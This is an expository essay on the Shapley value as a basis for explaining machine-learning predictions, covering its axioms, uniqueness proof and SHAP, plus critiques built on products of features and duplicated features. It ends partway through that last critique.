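# Are the Shapley axioms the right requirements for explaining a prediction?

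## The Shapley value and how it is applied to a prediction

A machine-learning model takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns a number. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, age and past defaults and return a probability of default. Feature attribution explains one such number by dividing it among the features, giving each a score for how far it moved the output up or down.

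One of the best-known ways to make the division is the Shapley value, a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can get by acting together, and Shapley did not design it to explain predictions. People who explain models favor it mainly because of a theorem showing that it is the only rule for dividing a total that satisfies four axioms, called efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should satisfy these axioms, and much of their disagreement is about details of the theorem and how a prediction becomes a game.

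### Dividing a joint payoff

Suppose several people produce a surplus together, and we know what each smaller group of them could have produced on its own. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, presents Shapley's problem as finding a fair and unique division of the surplus that takes all of those smaller groups into account. Shapley's introduction to *A value for n-person games* (1953) has a slightly different emphasis. He wanted players to be able to assess the prospect of having to play a game, just as they assess any other prospect. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the value as measuring a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The same number can therefore be read as a fair share or as an expectation, and both readings recur when people apply it to models.

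A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v that assigns a number v(S) to each set S of players, with v(∅) = 0. The marginal contribution of player i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 get 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together get 18, players 1 and 3 get 21, players 2 and 3 get 23, and all three get 25. Shapley's rule adds the players one at a time and credits each with the amount by which the group's value rises when they join. These amounts depend on the order in which the players join, so the rule averages them over every possible order.

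| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 25 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 25 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 25 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 25 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| Average | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 | 25 |

Player 1 brings 7 when arriving early and only 2 when arriving last, which is why the average falls below 7. Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so the average over orders collapses into a weighted sum over sets:

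φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over all sets S that do not contain i.

Here φᵢ(v) is the Shapley value of player i and |S| is the number of players in S. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! orders, the remaining players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and all n players can arrive in n! orders. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before i in a random order.

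### The four axioms

Let φ stand for any rule that takes a game and returns one number per player. The axioms are conditions on such a rule.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to what the full group gets, Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N). Every row in the table above sums to 25, so the averages must too. Serrano remarks that the name is a bit of a misnomer, because in some games the players would do better split into separate groups. Papers on explaining models often call the condition completeness instead.

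Symmetry requires that interchangeable players receive equal values. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).

The dummy axiom requires that if player i never makes a difference, meaning v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S, then φᵢ(v) = 0. It is also called null player or missingness.

One of Serrano's examples illustrates both symmetry and dummy. A parliament of 100 seats needs 51 votes to pass a law. Two parties hold 46 seats each, a third holds 5, and three more hold one seat each. Any two of the three biggest parties can pass a law, and the one-seat parties can never turn a losing alliance into a winning one. So the one-seat parties get zero, and the party with 5 seats gets one third, the same as each party with 46. Both axioms depend only on marginal contributions, not on a player's apparent size.

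Linearity is the condition that φᵢ(av + bw) = aφᵢ(v) + bφᵢ(w) for any two games v and w on the same players and any numbers a and b. Additivity is the special case where a and b both equal 1. Linearity is the least intuitive of the four axioms, and Serrano gives it less moral weight than the others, an objection that also matters for predictions. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, motivates it with the idea that if the players will face one of two equally likely games, their prospects before they know which should be the average of their prospects in each. Narahari (2012), in the lecture notes *The Shapley Value*, uses a cricket match in which the toss matters. A player's expected share before the toss should equal the average of the shares after winning and after losing it, weighted by the probability of each.

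Shapley listed three axioms, while most later texts list four, because his "carrier" axiom covers both efficiency and dummy. It requires any set containing every player who affects the payoff to divide the whole payoff among its members. Under his symmetry axiom, relabelling the players should not change what each one receives.

### Why only one rule satisfies them

The proof uses simple games called unanimity games. The unanimity game on a group T assigns 1 to every set that contains all of T and 0 to every other set. Suppose a rule φ satisfies the four axioms, and apply it to this game multiplied by any number c. A player outside T never changes the value, so that player gets 0 by the dummy axiom. Any two members of T are interchangeable, since a set that lacks either of them has value 0, so they get equal shares by symmetry. The shares add up to c by efficiency. Each member of T therefore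 gets c/|T|, so the axioms completely determine φ on these games.

Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. One can find the weights by working up from the smallest groups. Let c({i}) = v({i}) for each single player. For each larger group T, let c(T) be v(T) minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside T. Then v(S) is always the sum of the weights of the groups contained in S, and this is just what the weighted sum of unanimity games pays to S. (Narahari gets to the same place by showing that the 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games are linearly independent and so form a basis for the space of all games.) Linearity now carries the forced answer over from the simple games to v:

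φᵢ(v) = Σ c(T)/|T|, summing over all groups T that contain i.

Therefore at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms, and Shapley's formula is that rule. It satisfies them because the payments in each order of arrival add up to v(N), a player who never changes the value receives nothing in any order, the weights depend only on how many players are in a set, and the whole expression is linear in v.

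In the three-player game, the weights are 7, 11 and 14 for the single players, 0 for the pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3}, −2 for {2, 3} and −5 for all three. Player 1 gets 7 − 5/3 ≈ 5.33, as before. Negative weights indicate overlap. For example, players 2 and 3 achieve less together than the sum of what each achieves alone.

The same overlap puts this game outside Shapley's original theorem, which covered only superadditive games, those in which two separate groups never lose by merging. A prediction can easily break that condition, for instance when two features carry much the same information. In *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, Dubey (1975) proved the theorem for all games. He also found that uniqueness can fail when the axioms are required only within a narrower class. One such class contains the games in which every set is worth 0 or 1 and an extra player never lowers the value. If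 two of these games are added together, and neither is the game that is 0 everywhere, the full group is worth 2, so the sum is outside the class and additivity does not apply. Dubey needed a modified axiom to get the Shapley value back. The theorem is about a rule for a large family of games, so it cannot be read as a statement about a single game.

Each of the four axioms is needed, because dropping any one of them allows other simple rules. Doubling the Shapley value violates only efficiency. Giving each player its marginal contribution in one fixed order violates only symmetry. Splitting v(N) equally among all players violates only dummy, and splitting it equally among the players who are not dummies violates only linearity. Young showed in 1985 that a single condition on marginal contributions can replace both dummy and linearity and still lead to the Shapley value.

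### Turning a prediction into a game

To explain a prediction f(x), the output of a model f on an input x (the instance), we treat the features as the players of a game. The value of a set S of features should then be the model's output given only the features in S. Most models cannot run on part of an input, so the missing features need substitute values. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, compared the existing methods and found that all of them hold the features in S at their values in x, vary the others over some reference population, and take the mean output. The Shapley value of a feature in this game is its SHAP score.

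With no features fixed, v(∅) is the model's average output, which is rarely zero. Merrick and Taly subtract that average from the value of every set so that v(∅) = 0, as the theorem assumes. The subtraction doesn't change any marginal contribution, so one can instead skip it and restate efficiency as the requirement that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output. If the average default risk is 0.12 and the model predicts 0.30 for an applicant, the attributions add up to 0.18.

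Two methods of varying the absent features are in common use. The interventional method draws them from the population without regard to the fixed values, so that v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S holds the fixed values and X_rest is a random draw of the others. The conditional method draws them only from cases that share the fixed values, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Merrick and Taly have a toy model that recommends an applicant to a moving company exactly when the applicant is male. In their population, 90 percent of applicants are male, and every applicant who is good at lifting is male. If only the feature "good at lifting" is fixed, the interventional value is 0.9 and the conditional value is 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent of one another. The name SHAP has been used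 for both. Merrick and Taly read SHAP as originally defined and TreeSHAP, its version for tree models, as conditional, and KernelSHAP, its version for arbitrary models, as interventional. Each method yields a proper game, so the uniqueness theorem holds for both.

### A worked example with an interaction

As an example, the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ has two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Because the features are independent, interventional and conditional averages are the same. For the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, the model's output is 6.

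| Features fixed at 1 | 3x₁ | x₂ | 2x₁x₂ | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| x₁ | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| x₂ | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| both | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the average output from 2.5 to 4.5, a contribution of 2, and x₂ then adds 1.5. If x₂ comes first, it adds 1, and x₁ then adds 2.5. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ an attribution of 2.25 and x₂ an attribution of 1.25. They sum to 3.5, which is the prediction of 6 minus the average output of 2.5.

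Fixing x₁ alone adds 2 and fixing x₂ alone adds 1, while fixing both adds 3.5. The extra 0.5 is the weight of the unanimity game on the pair, and each feature gets half of it, 0.25. By linearity, we can also compute the values term by term. The term 3x₁ is 1.5 above its average, which all goes to x₁. The term x₂ is 0.5 above its average, which all goes to x₂. The product term is 1.5 above its average, and symmetry gives each feature 0.75 because both play the same role in it. The totals are again 2.25 and 1.25.

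The equal split does not depend on anything else in the model. The coefficient on x₁ is three times the coefficient on x₂, but each feature still gets half of the interaction. Similarly, an effect that appears only when five particular features are all fixed is divided equally among those five.

The scores also apply to a single instance rather than to the model as a whole. For x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the output is 3, and the same calculation gives scores of 1.75 for x₁ and −1.25 for x₂, for a total of 0.5. The value of x₁ is 1 in both instances, but its score differs because the effect of the interaction depends on x₂. A negative score means that the feature's value lowered the output.

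### How the formula reached machine learning

Computing Shapley values exactly requires a value for every subset of the features. That is four values for two features and more than a billion for thirty, so in practice nearly everyone estimates. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a common method, which is to draw orders of arrival at random and average each feature's marginal contributions over the sample.

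In *Analysis of Regression in Game Theory Approach* (2001), Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin treated the predictors in a linear regression as players and the share of variance explained as the payoff, because ordinary coefficients become hard to interpret when predictors are correlated. Their scores describe a whole dataset. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), using sampling to keep the computation manageable. Their *Explaining Prediction Models and Individual Predictions with Feature Contributions* (2014) developed the method further for both classification and regression models. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named the approach SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that several existing attribution methods share one additive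 form, and they used a uniqueness theorem to argue that Shapley values are the only scores of that form with the properties they thought an explanation should have. They also introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates these scores by fitting a weighted linear regression to the values of sampled feature sets.

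## The case for the axioms

The uniqueness theorem gives a reason to use Shapley values only to someone who already wants explanations to satisfy the axioms. Defenders therefore have to show why a loan applicant or an auditor would want this. They have mostly argued for the axioms one at a time, by describing what each guarantees to the person who receives the explanation.

### What each axiom guarantees

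The efficiency axiom requires the scores to sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output, leaving no remainder that could hide an embarrassing factor. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, add that this fixed total normalizes the scores, which makes them easier to compare across instances and models.

For yes-or-no decisions, the total has a concrete meaning. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace a person's features with random draws from the population and measure how likely the decision is to change. When they replace all the features, that probability is the share of the population that gets a different decision. If a bank refuses 95 percent of applicants, the influences of a refused applicant's features add up to 0.05, while those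 of an approved applicant's features add up to 0.95. Datta and colleagues find this natural, because when a bank refuses nearly everyone, a random change to a refused applicant's features is unlikely to help.

Symmetry prevents a score from depending on a feature's name or its position in the dataset. It also splits every interaction equally among the features involved. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argue that these features are equally responsible for the interaction, since it would not exist if any one of them were missing. They built their method by breaking the prediction into interactions and dividing each one equally, and only then proved that the result is the Shapley value. This construction still uses linearity, because a feature's score is the sum of its shares of separate interactions, but linearity looks more natural here than as an axiom about adding games.

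The dummy axiom gives no credit to a feature whose marginal contributions are all zero. This matters most when someone suspects discrimination. Datta and colleagues describe a moving company that selects applicants by lifting ability, unlike the company in Merrick and Taly's example, which selects them by gender. The classifier approves 20 percent of women. Replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random value doesn't change that rate, but doing the same with lifting ability raises it. A report on this classifier should give gender a score of zero. That could matter in court, where the company may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. Whether the axiom ensures a score of zero depends on the value function. Under conditional averaging, a feature that the model ignores can still have nonzero marginal contributions because it correlates with one that the model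 uses.

These three axioms together don't guarantee that any effect a feature has on the output will show up in the scores, though Štrumbelj and Kononenko claim they do. A feature that never matters must get zero, but a feature that does matter can also get zero if its positive and negative contributions cancel out on average.

Linearity is useful for models made of other models, such as a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. If income has a score of 0.10 in one model and 0.04 in another, it has a score of 0.07 in their average, so anyone who has the members' explanations can work out the ensemble's. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) similarly compare a person with one reference individual at a time and average the scores, which gives the interventional SHAP score for the whole reference group.

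Chen and colleagues also use efficiency to explain models that take other models' outputs as inputs. A bank's model may use a credit score that another company computes, and the two companies may be unable to share their models. Suppose the bank attributes 0.12 of an applicant's risk to a credit score 60 points below the reference, and the credit company attributes 45 of those points to missed payments and 15 to a short credit history. Chen and colleagues' method, DeepSHAP, divides the 0.12 in the same proportions, giving 0.09 to missed payments and 0.03 to the short history. Efficiency at each stage ensures that the final attributions add up to the full 0.12, although in general they only approximate the Shapley values of the combined model.

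### The failure of one-at-a-time methods

Early defenders also pointed to faults in the methods they wanted to replace. Štrumbelj and Kononenko criticized methods that hide one feature at a time and record how far the prediction moves. In their example, the expression "1 OR 1" stays true when either value is hidden, so these methods assign no importance to either one. Shapley values start from the chance that the expression is true when both values are unknown, which is 3/4. Learning either value raises that chance to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. The two values therefore split the 1/4 increase equally, with 1/8 each.

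Leave-one-out assigns too much total credit when a model outputs 1 only if two features are both present. Removing either one lowers the output to 0, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to 2.

Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on census-type records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then replaced the features of 19,537 people one at a time with random values. For more than half of these people, no single feature had any influence on the classification. An explanation that gives every feature zero is of little use, so this result is strong evidence for looking at sets of features.

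The need to look at sets of features is weaker evidence for the Shapley value in particular, because other rules look at sets too. Datta and colleagues describe the Shapley value as one of many reasonable measures, and they also review the Banzhaf index and the Deegan-Packel index, both from the study of voting power. These rules weight sets differently. The Shapley value amounts to choosing a set size at random, with every size equally likely, and then choosing a set of that size at random. Whether this weighting is sensible depends on the application, and Datta and colleagues use the axioms to justify their choice.

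### Young's theorem

These defenders had the most trouble with linearity. Štrumbelj and Kononenko interpreted the other three axioms for predictions, but not additivity. Datta and colleagues wrote that it "makes little intuitive sense" in their setting, because multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant would have to multiply every score by the same constant. This is not a good objection, since efficiency alone requires the total to be multiplied by that constant. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, set linearity aside because they never combine games when they explain a language model's output.

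Without linearity, however, the axioms also allow an equal split among all non-dummy features. This gives a barely relevant feature as much credit as the most important one, so some further requirement is needed to rule it out.

In 1985, H. Peyton Young found a replacement, which he called strong monotonicity. For any two games v and w with the same players, if player i's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in v as in w, then i's score must be too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity.

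Monotonicity implies that a player whose marginal contributions are identical in two games must get the same score in both, because the condition applies in both directions. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a short proof that relies mainly on this fact and illustrates it with the following three games.

| Set | Game v | Game w | Game z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
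| {1, 2} | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose we want to know what player 2 must get in v. In z, all three players are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1. Player 3 makes the same marginal contributions in w as in z (0 alone, 2 to either of the others, 1 to both), so it must get 1 in w too. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in w, so they each get 1.5 of the remaining 3. Player 2 makes the same marginal contributions in v as in w, so it must get 1.5 in v, which is also what Shapley's formula gives. Pintér shows that one can build a chain like this for any player in any game.

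The argument never requires adding two games together. The dummy axiom also follows, because a player who never contributes has the same marginal contributions as in a game where every set is worth zero, and everyone gets zero in that game. Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms do not determine a single rule for games where an extra player always raises the value, and proves that Young's axioms do.

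Young's theorem answers the complaint that linearity is only a mathematical convenience. Any rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity is linear, so a critic who accepts those three axioms cannot reject linearity alone. The theorem does not answer critics who object to the consequences of linearity, such as the equal division of every interaction, because Young's axioms give the same scores. Those critics have to reject efficiency, symmetry or monotonicity.

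Monotonicity is also a stronger commitment than it seems, because it applies to the size of a score and not to its share of the total or its rank. Player 2 gets 1.5 in both v and w, but the total is 3 in v and 4 in w, so player 2's share falls from a half to three eighths. A user who looks mainly at which feature comes first can still see a feature drop in the list after its contributions rise, if another feature's contributions rise by more.

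### From monotonicity to consistency

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Young's theorem to predictions. They considered explanations that give each feature a number and reconstruct the model's output as a constant plus the numbers of the features that are present. Six existing methods had this form, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the instance, and DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's behavior on the instance with its behavior on a reference input. Lundberg and Lee proposed three properties that such an explanation should have.

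Local accuracy is efficiency under another name. Missingness requires a zero score for any feature that is absent from the input in the first place, such as a word that does not occur in the text. Many papers use this name for the dummy axiom, but Lundberg and Lee's condition is narrower, and they added it mainly to fit the game theory to their class of explanations. Consistency is Young's monotonicity, with two models in place of two games. Write fₓ(S) for the value of a set S when the model is f and the instance is x. For two models f and f′, if

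f′ₓ(S ∪ {i}) − f′ₓ(S) ≥ fₓ(S ∪ {i}) − fₓ(S) for every set S that does not contain i,

then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x). If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever else is present, the feature's score must not fall.

Reasonable-looking methods can violate this by lowering a feature's score when the feature matters more. One simple method for decision trees follows the instance down its path and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. Suppose fever and cough are independent, each equally likely to be present or absent, and a patient has both. Model A outputs 8 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. Its tree splits on fever first, so the average output goes from 2 to 4 and then to 8, and cough gets 4. Model B is the same except that cough always adds 1, and its tree splits on cough first. The average goes from 2.5 to 5 and then to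 9, and cough gets 2.5. Cough matters more in B, but its score drops because the order of the splits has changed. The Shapley value of cough rises from 3 to 3.5, while that of fever stays at 3.

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) argues for using SHAP on tree models mainly because it is consistent. Existing methods for tree ensembles had the other properties but not consistency, so SHAP is a strict improvement by that standard. Consistency also has a practical use. Datta and colleagues give the example of a person who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently larger effect on one decision than on the other, its score in that report should be higher. The same applies to a company that wants to know whether a retrained model relies more on a sensitive feature.

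Lundberg and Lee also compared their scores with people's intuitions, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group of 30 people saw a sickness score that was 5 when a patient had either fever or cough, 2 when the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. They divided the 2 points of a patient with both between the two symptoms. Another group of 52 read about three men who together earned $1 for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group divided the resulting $5 among them. Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

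This is modest support. The participants had to assign credit for a total, so the task already favoured efficiency, and Shapley values were invented for dividing money among people. In the sickness case, any efficient and symmetric rule gives 1 point to each symptom. The second case is more informative because the Shapley values of $3, $2 and $0 differ from an equal split between the two men who matter, which would give them $2.50 each. Neither case tested whether the scores helped anyone to understand or predict a model.

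Lundberg and Lee's theorem also had a gap, because it left out symmetry, which they claimed followed from consistency. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample, the rule that credits each feature with its marginal contribution in one fixed order. If two interchangeable features are each worth 1 alone and 3 together, the one that joins first gets 1 and the other gets 2, so the rule is not symmetric. But the scores add up to the total, and each score is a single marginal contribution, so it can't fall when the feature's contributions rise. The rule therefore satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, the three properties Lundberg and Lee required. Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that adds symmetry and restricts both symmetry and consistency to the features present in the input. The Shapley value is still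 the only solution, but symmetry has to be justified separately. Someone who would rather credit causes before their effects can do so without giving up the other three properties.

### One rule for each game

Both versions of the theorem show that only one rule satisfies the axioms for a given way of turning predictions into games, but they don't determine which way to use. Lundberg and Lee state that their result holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a particular way of representing absent features. The early defenders of the axioms represented absent features in different ways. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give every possible value of an absent feature equal weight, Datta and colleagues draw the values from the population, and Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages. Each of these games has a unique Shapley value, and the three values can differ for the same prediction.

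Chen and colleagues use a model that predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years to show how much the choice of reference group can matter. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, age and sex were prominent in the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, the effect of sex disappeared, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They regard the reference group as part of the question. An epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare this man with a population full of young women, so the second explanation may well be more useful, but the axioms give no reason to prefer it.

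For some outputs, defining a game first requires choosing how to turn the output into a number. In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) explain search engines, which return an ordered list of documents. They score each ordering with a measure of ranking quality, and prove that the Shapley value is the only attribution with the desired properties for any measure in a large family. Different measures in that family can lead to different explanations. Chowdhury and colleagues still conclude that satisfying the axioms makes an attribution method fair and consistent, and therefore trustworthy for users. The theorem doesn't establish trustworthiness, since the unique scores may be for a game that doesn't match the user's question.

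Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so, as Naudot and colleagues point out, the same set of features can have a different value each time someone runs the model. Efficiency can then fail, because its proof adds and subtracts each intermediate value once, and values from two separate runs need not cancel. Storing the first result for each set and reusing it restores efficiency, but this fixes one of the many games that the random outputs could have produced. Someone who repeats the whole procedure can therefore get different scores that satisfy the axioms just as well.

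### The pragmatic defence

Defending SHAP does not require claiming that it is the one correct explanation. Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, defends it on other grounds in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He argues against "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use an explanation method until researchers have defined precisely what it measures. He accepts criticisms of these methods as guidance for research, but argues that people need to interpret their models in practice, and that the right test of a method is whether it does more good than harm. By that test, a paper that constructs a misleading case does not show that people should abandon the method.

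Molnar admits that measuring whether SHAP does more good than harm would require a representative sample of real uses and a definition of success, and he considers this infeasible. SHAP's net benefit is therefore about as unproven as its net harm. He relies partly on his own experience, which he calls anecdotal, that SHAP and other interpretation methods usually gave a coherent picture of a model.

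He also has a more theoretical argument. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average value. Plotting the scores therefore recovers the slope, and in models that add up a separate curve for each feature, it recovers the curves. This shows that SHAP reflects what the model does, but it is a weak argument for the axioms. With interventional averaging, a feature in such a model makes the same marginal contribution whichever features come before it, so leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value give the same scores as SHAP. The three rules differ only when features interact, and Molnar says that interpretation becomes "a bit tricky" in that case.

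Some critics use formal logic to construct classifiers in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger score than a relevant one. Molnar's essay does not discuss them. His toaster argument would apply to them, since they too start from particular cases, but its strength depends on how often such cases occur in the models people use.

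## The case that the axioms do not fit predictions

Defenders of the axioms start from what a person might want from an explanation, such as a total that adds up or a zero for an unused feature. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley scores often don't provide what people want. Part of their paper discusses what that is, and the rest is mathematical, with examples small enough to check by hand. They are worth checking because the axiom at fault is not always the one an example seems to illustrate.

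### Adding two games

Game theorists doubted additivity long before anyone applied it to models. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, call the axiom "mathematically convenient but hard to motivate", because how people behave when they play two games together may have nothing to do with how they would behave in either one. They also quote Luce and Raiffa, who wrote in an earlier book that the axiom "strikes us as a flaw in the concept of value". Kumar and colleagues attribute to Osborne and Rubinstein the remark that additivity is "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy.

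Osborne and Rubinstein's reason for doubting additivity doesn't apply when the players are features, because features don't behave in any way. But additivity still has no reason in its favor. A loan applicant who wants to know why a model gave her a default risk of 0.30 has one model and one set of inputs, so she has no second game to add. Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games has no particular meaning in her situation.

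The sum is meaningful when the model is itself a sum, because adding two models adds their games. Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values suit linear models with independent features, because the scores follow the coefficients. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ with both averages at zero, the features get scores of 6 and 1 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Without additivity, we could instead split the total equally among all features that are not dummies, and both would get 3.5. Kumar and colleagues conclude that an attribution must satisfy additivity to be meaningful for an additive model. They find no comparable justification for other models.

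One answer is that the theorem needs less additivity than it seems to. Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game even if they apply only to games made by adding and subtracting that game's own subgames. A subgame keeps only some of the players, which for a prediction means that some features always stay unknown. The loan applicant therefore doesn't have to consider other models or applicants, but she still has to accept that scores should add up across subgames of her own game.

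The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. Osborne and Rubinstein use a condition called balanced contributions, which requires that the change in player i's value when player j leaves the game equals the change in j's value when i leaves. They prove that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the full total that meets this condition in every game. They defend the condition by arguing that if one player threatens to leave unless given a larger share, another can reply that the first would lose just as much if the second left. Basteck and Huettner (2023) replace additivity with immunity to manipulation, meaning that no group of players can gain by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by lowering its own worth.

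These results show that additivity isn't arbitrary. They do less to justify Shapley values for predictions, because features such as a loan applicant's income have no interests, so they can't threaten to leave or gain as a group by manipulating their scores. Young's monotonicity condition applies better to predictions because it doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

### A product of three features

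Kumar and colleagues' main example of a non-additive model is the product f = x₁x₂x₃, whose features are independent and average zero. For the instance x₁ = 10, x₂ = 0.1, x₃ = 2, the output is 2. If we fix only x₁, the average output is 10 × 0 × 0 = 0. If we fix x₁ and x₃, it is 20 × 0 = 0. The average stays at 0 until all three features are fixed, when it becomes 2. The last feature to be fixed therefore gets the full 2, whatever the order. Each feature comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/3.

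For a product of any number d of independent features that average zero, every feature likewise gets f(x)/d, whatever its value. Kumar and colleagues object that someone may read the scores as a guide to which changes would move the prediction most. They argue that Shapley values are as uninformative for that purpose about a product as the equal split is about a linear model. The table shows how changing one feature at a time affects the output of 2.

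| Feature | Value | Score | Output if we add 0.1 | Output if we add 10 percent | Output at the feature's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 0.67 | 2.02 | 2.2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| x₃ | 2 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0 |

Adding 0.1 to x₂ doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to x₁ hardly changes it, so equal scores are misleading about changes of a fixed size. They are accurate about percentage changes and about what happens when a feature returns to its average. The example is a problem only for people who want the scores to describe fixed changes, as many users probably do.

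This example also isn't evidence against additivity, although Kumar and colleagues present it in their discussion of that axiom. The value is 0 for every set except the full one, so this is the unanimity game on all three features, multiplied by 2. Symmetry and efficiency alone determine its Shapley values, so removing additivity would not change them.

Removing symmetry would allow other answers, but they would be no better. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider the same product with all three features equal to 1 and a rule that gives the whole output to the third feature. That rule is no more informative about which changes matter, since an arbitrary order determines which feature gets the output. Removing efficiency doesn't distinguish the features either. Leave-one-out gives each feature 2, and the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's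 marginal contributions over all sets of the other features with equal weight, gives each 0.5.

The real problem is that averaging has already removed the differences among the features before any axiom applies. If we replace x₂ with random draws, the output is 20 times the draw and swings widely around 0. If we replace x₁, the output is only 0.2 times the draw and stays close to 0. Both averages are exactly 0, and the game contains nothing but averages. A game with a different output can tell the features apart. Suppose that the features are always positive and that their logarithms average zero, and that we explain the logarithm of the output. The product becomes a sum, and the three scores are 2.30, −2.30 and 0.69. They now show that x₂ pulled the output down. (This is a different population, since features that are always positive can't average zero.)

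### An exact copy of a feature

The axioms have a more serious problem when two features carry the same information. Suppose a model uses features A and B. For a particular instance, fixing either feature alone raises the average output by 4, and fixing both raises it by 6. Each feature adds 4 if it is fixed first and 2 if it is fixed second, so A and B both get a Shapley value of 3.

Now add a third feature, C, that always equals B. Kumar and colleagues use conditional averaging, so fixing C also fixes B. {C} is worth 4, {A, C} is worth 6, {B, C} is still worth 4, and all three features together are worth 6. The marginal contributions are as follows.

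| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The prediction and the information behind it are the same as before, but A now ranks well ahead of B. Adding the scores of B and C doesn't recover the old result, because together they get 3.33 and B alone used to get 3. The total changed because A used to come before B's information in half of the orders and now does so in only a third of them. The scores depend on how many columns of the dataset hold the same information, so if nine columns all held B's, A would get 2.2 and each of the nine would get 0.42.

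Kumar and colleagues give an example of why this matters. Suppose that B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that happens to match it perfectly. An auditor who lists only A and B reports an influence of 3 for the sensitive feature, and an auditor who lists all three reports 1.67. Both have followed the axioms. (Copies cause related trouble when people use Shapley values to select features.)

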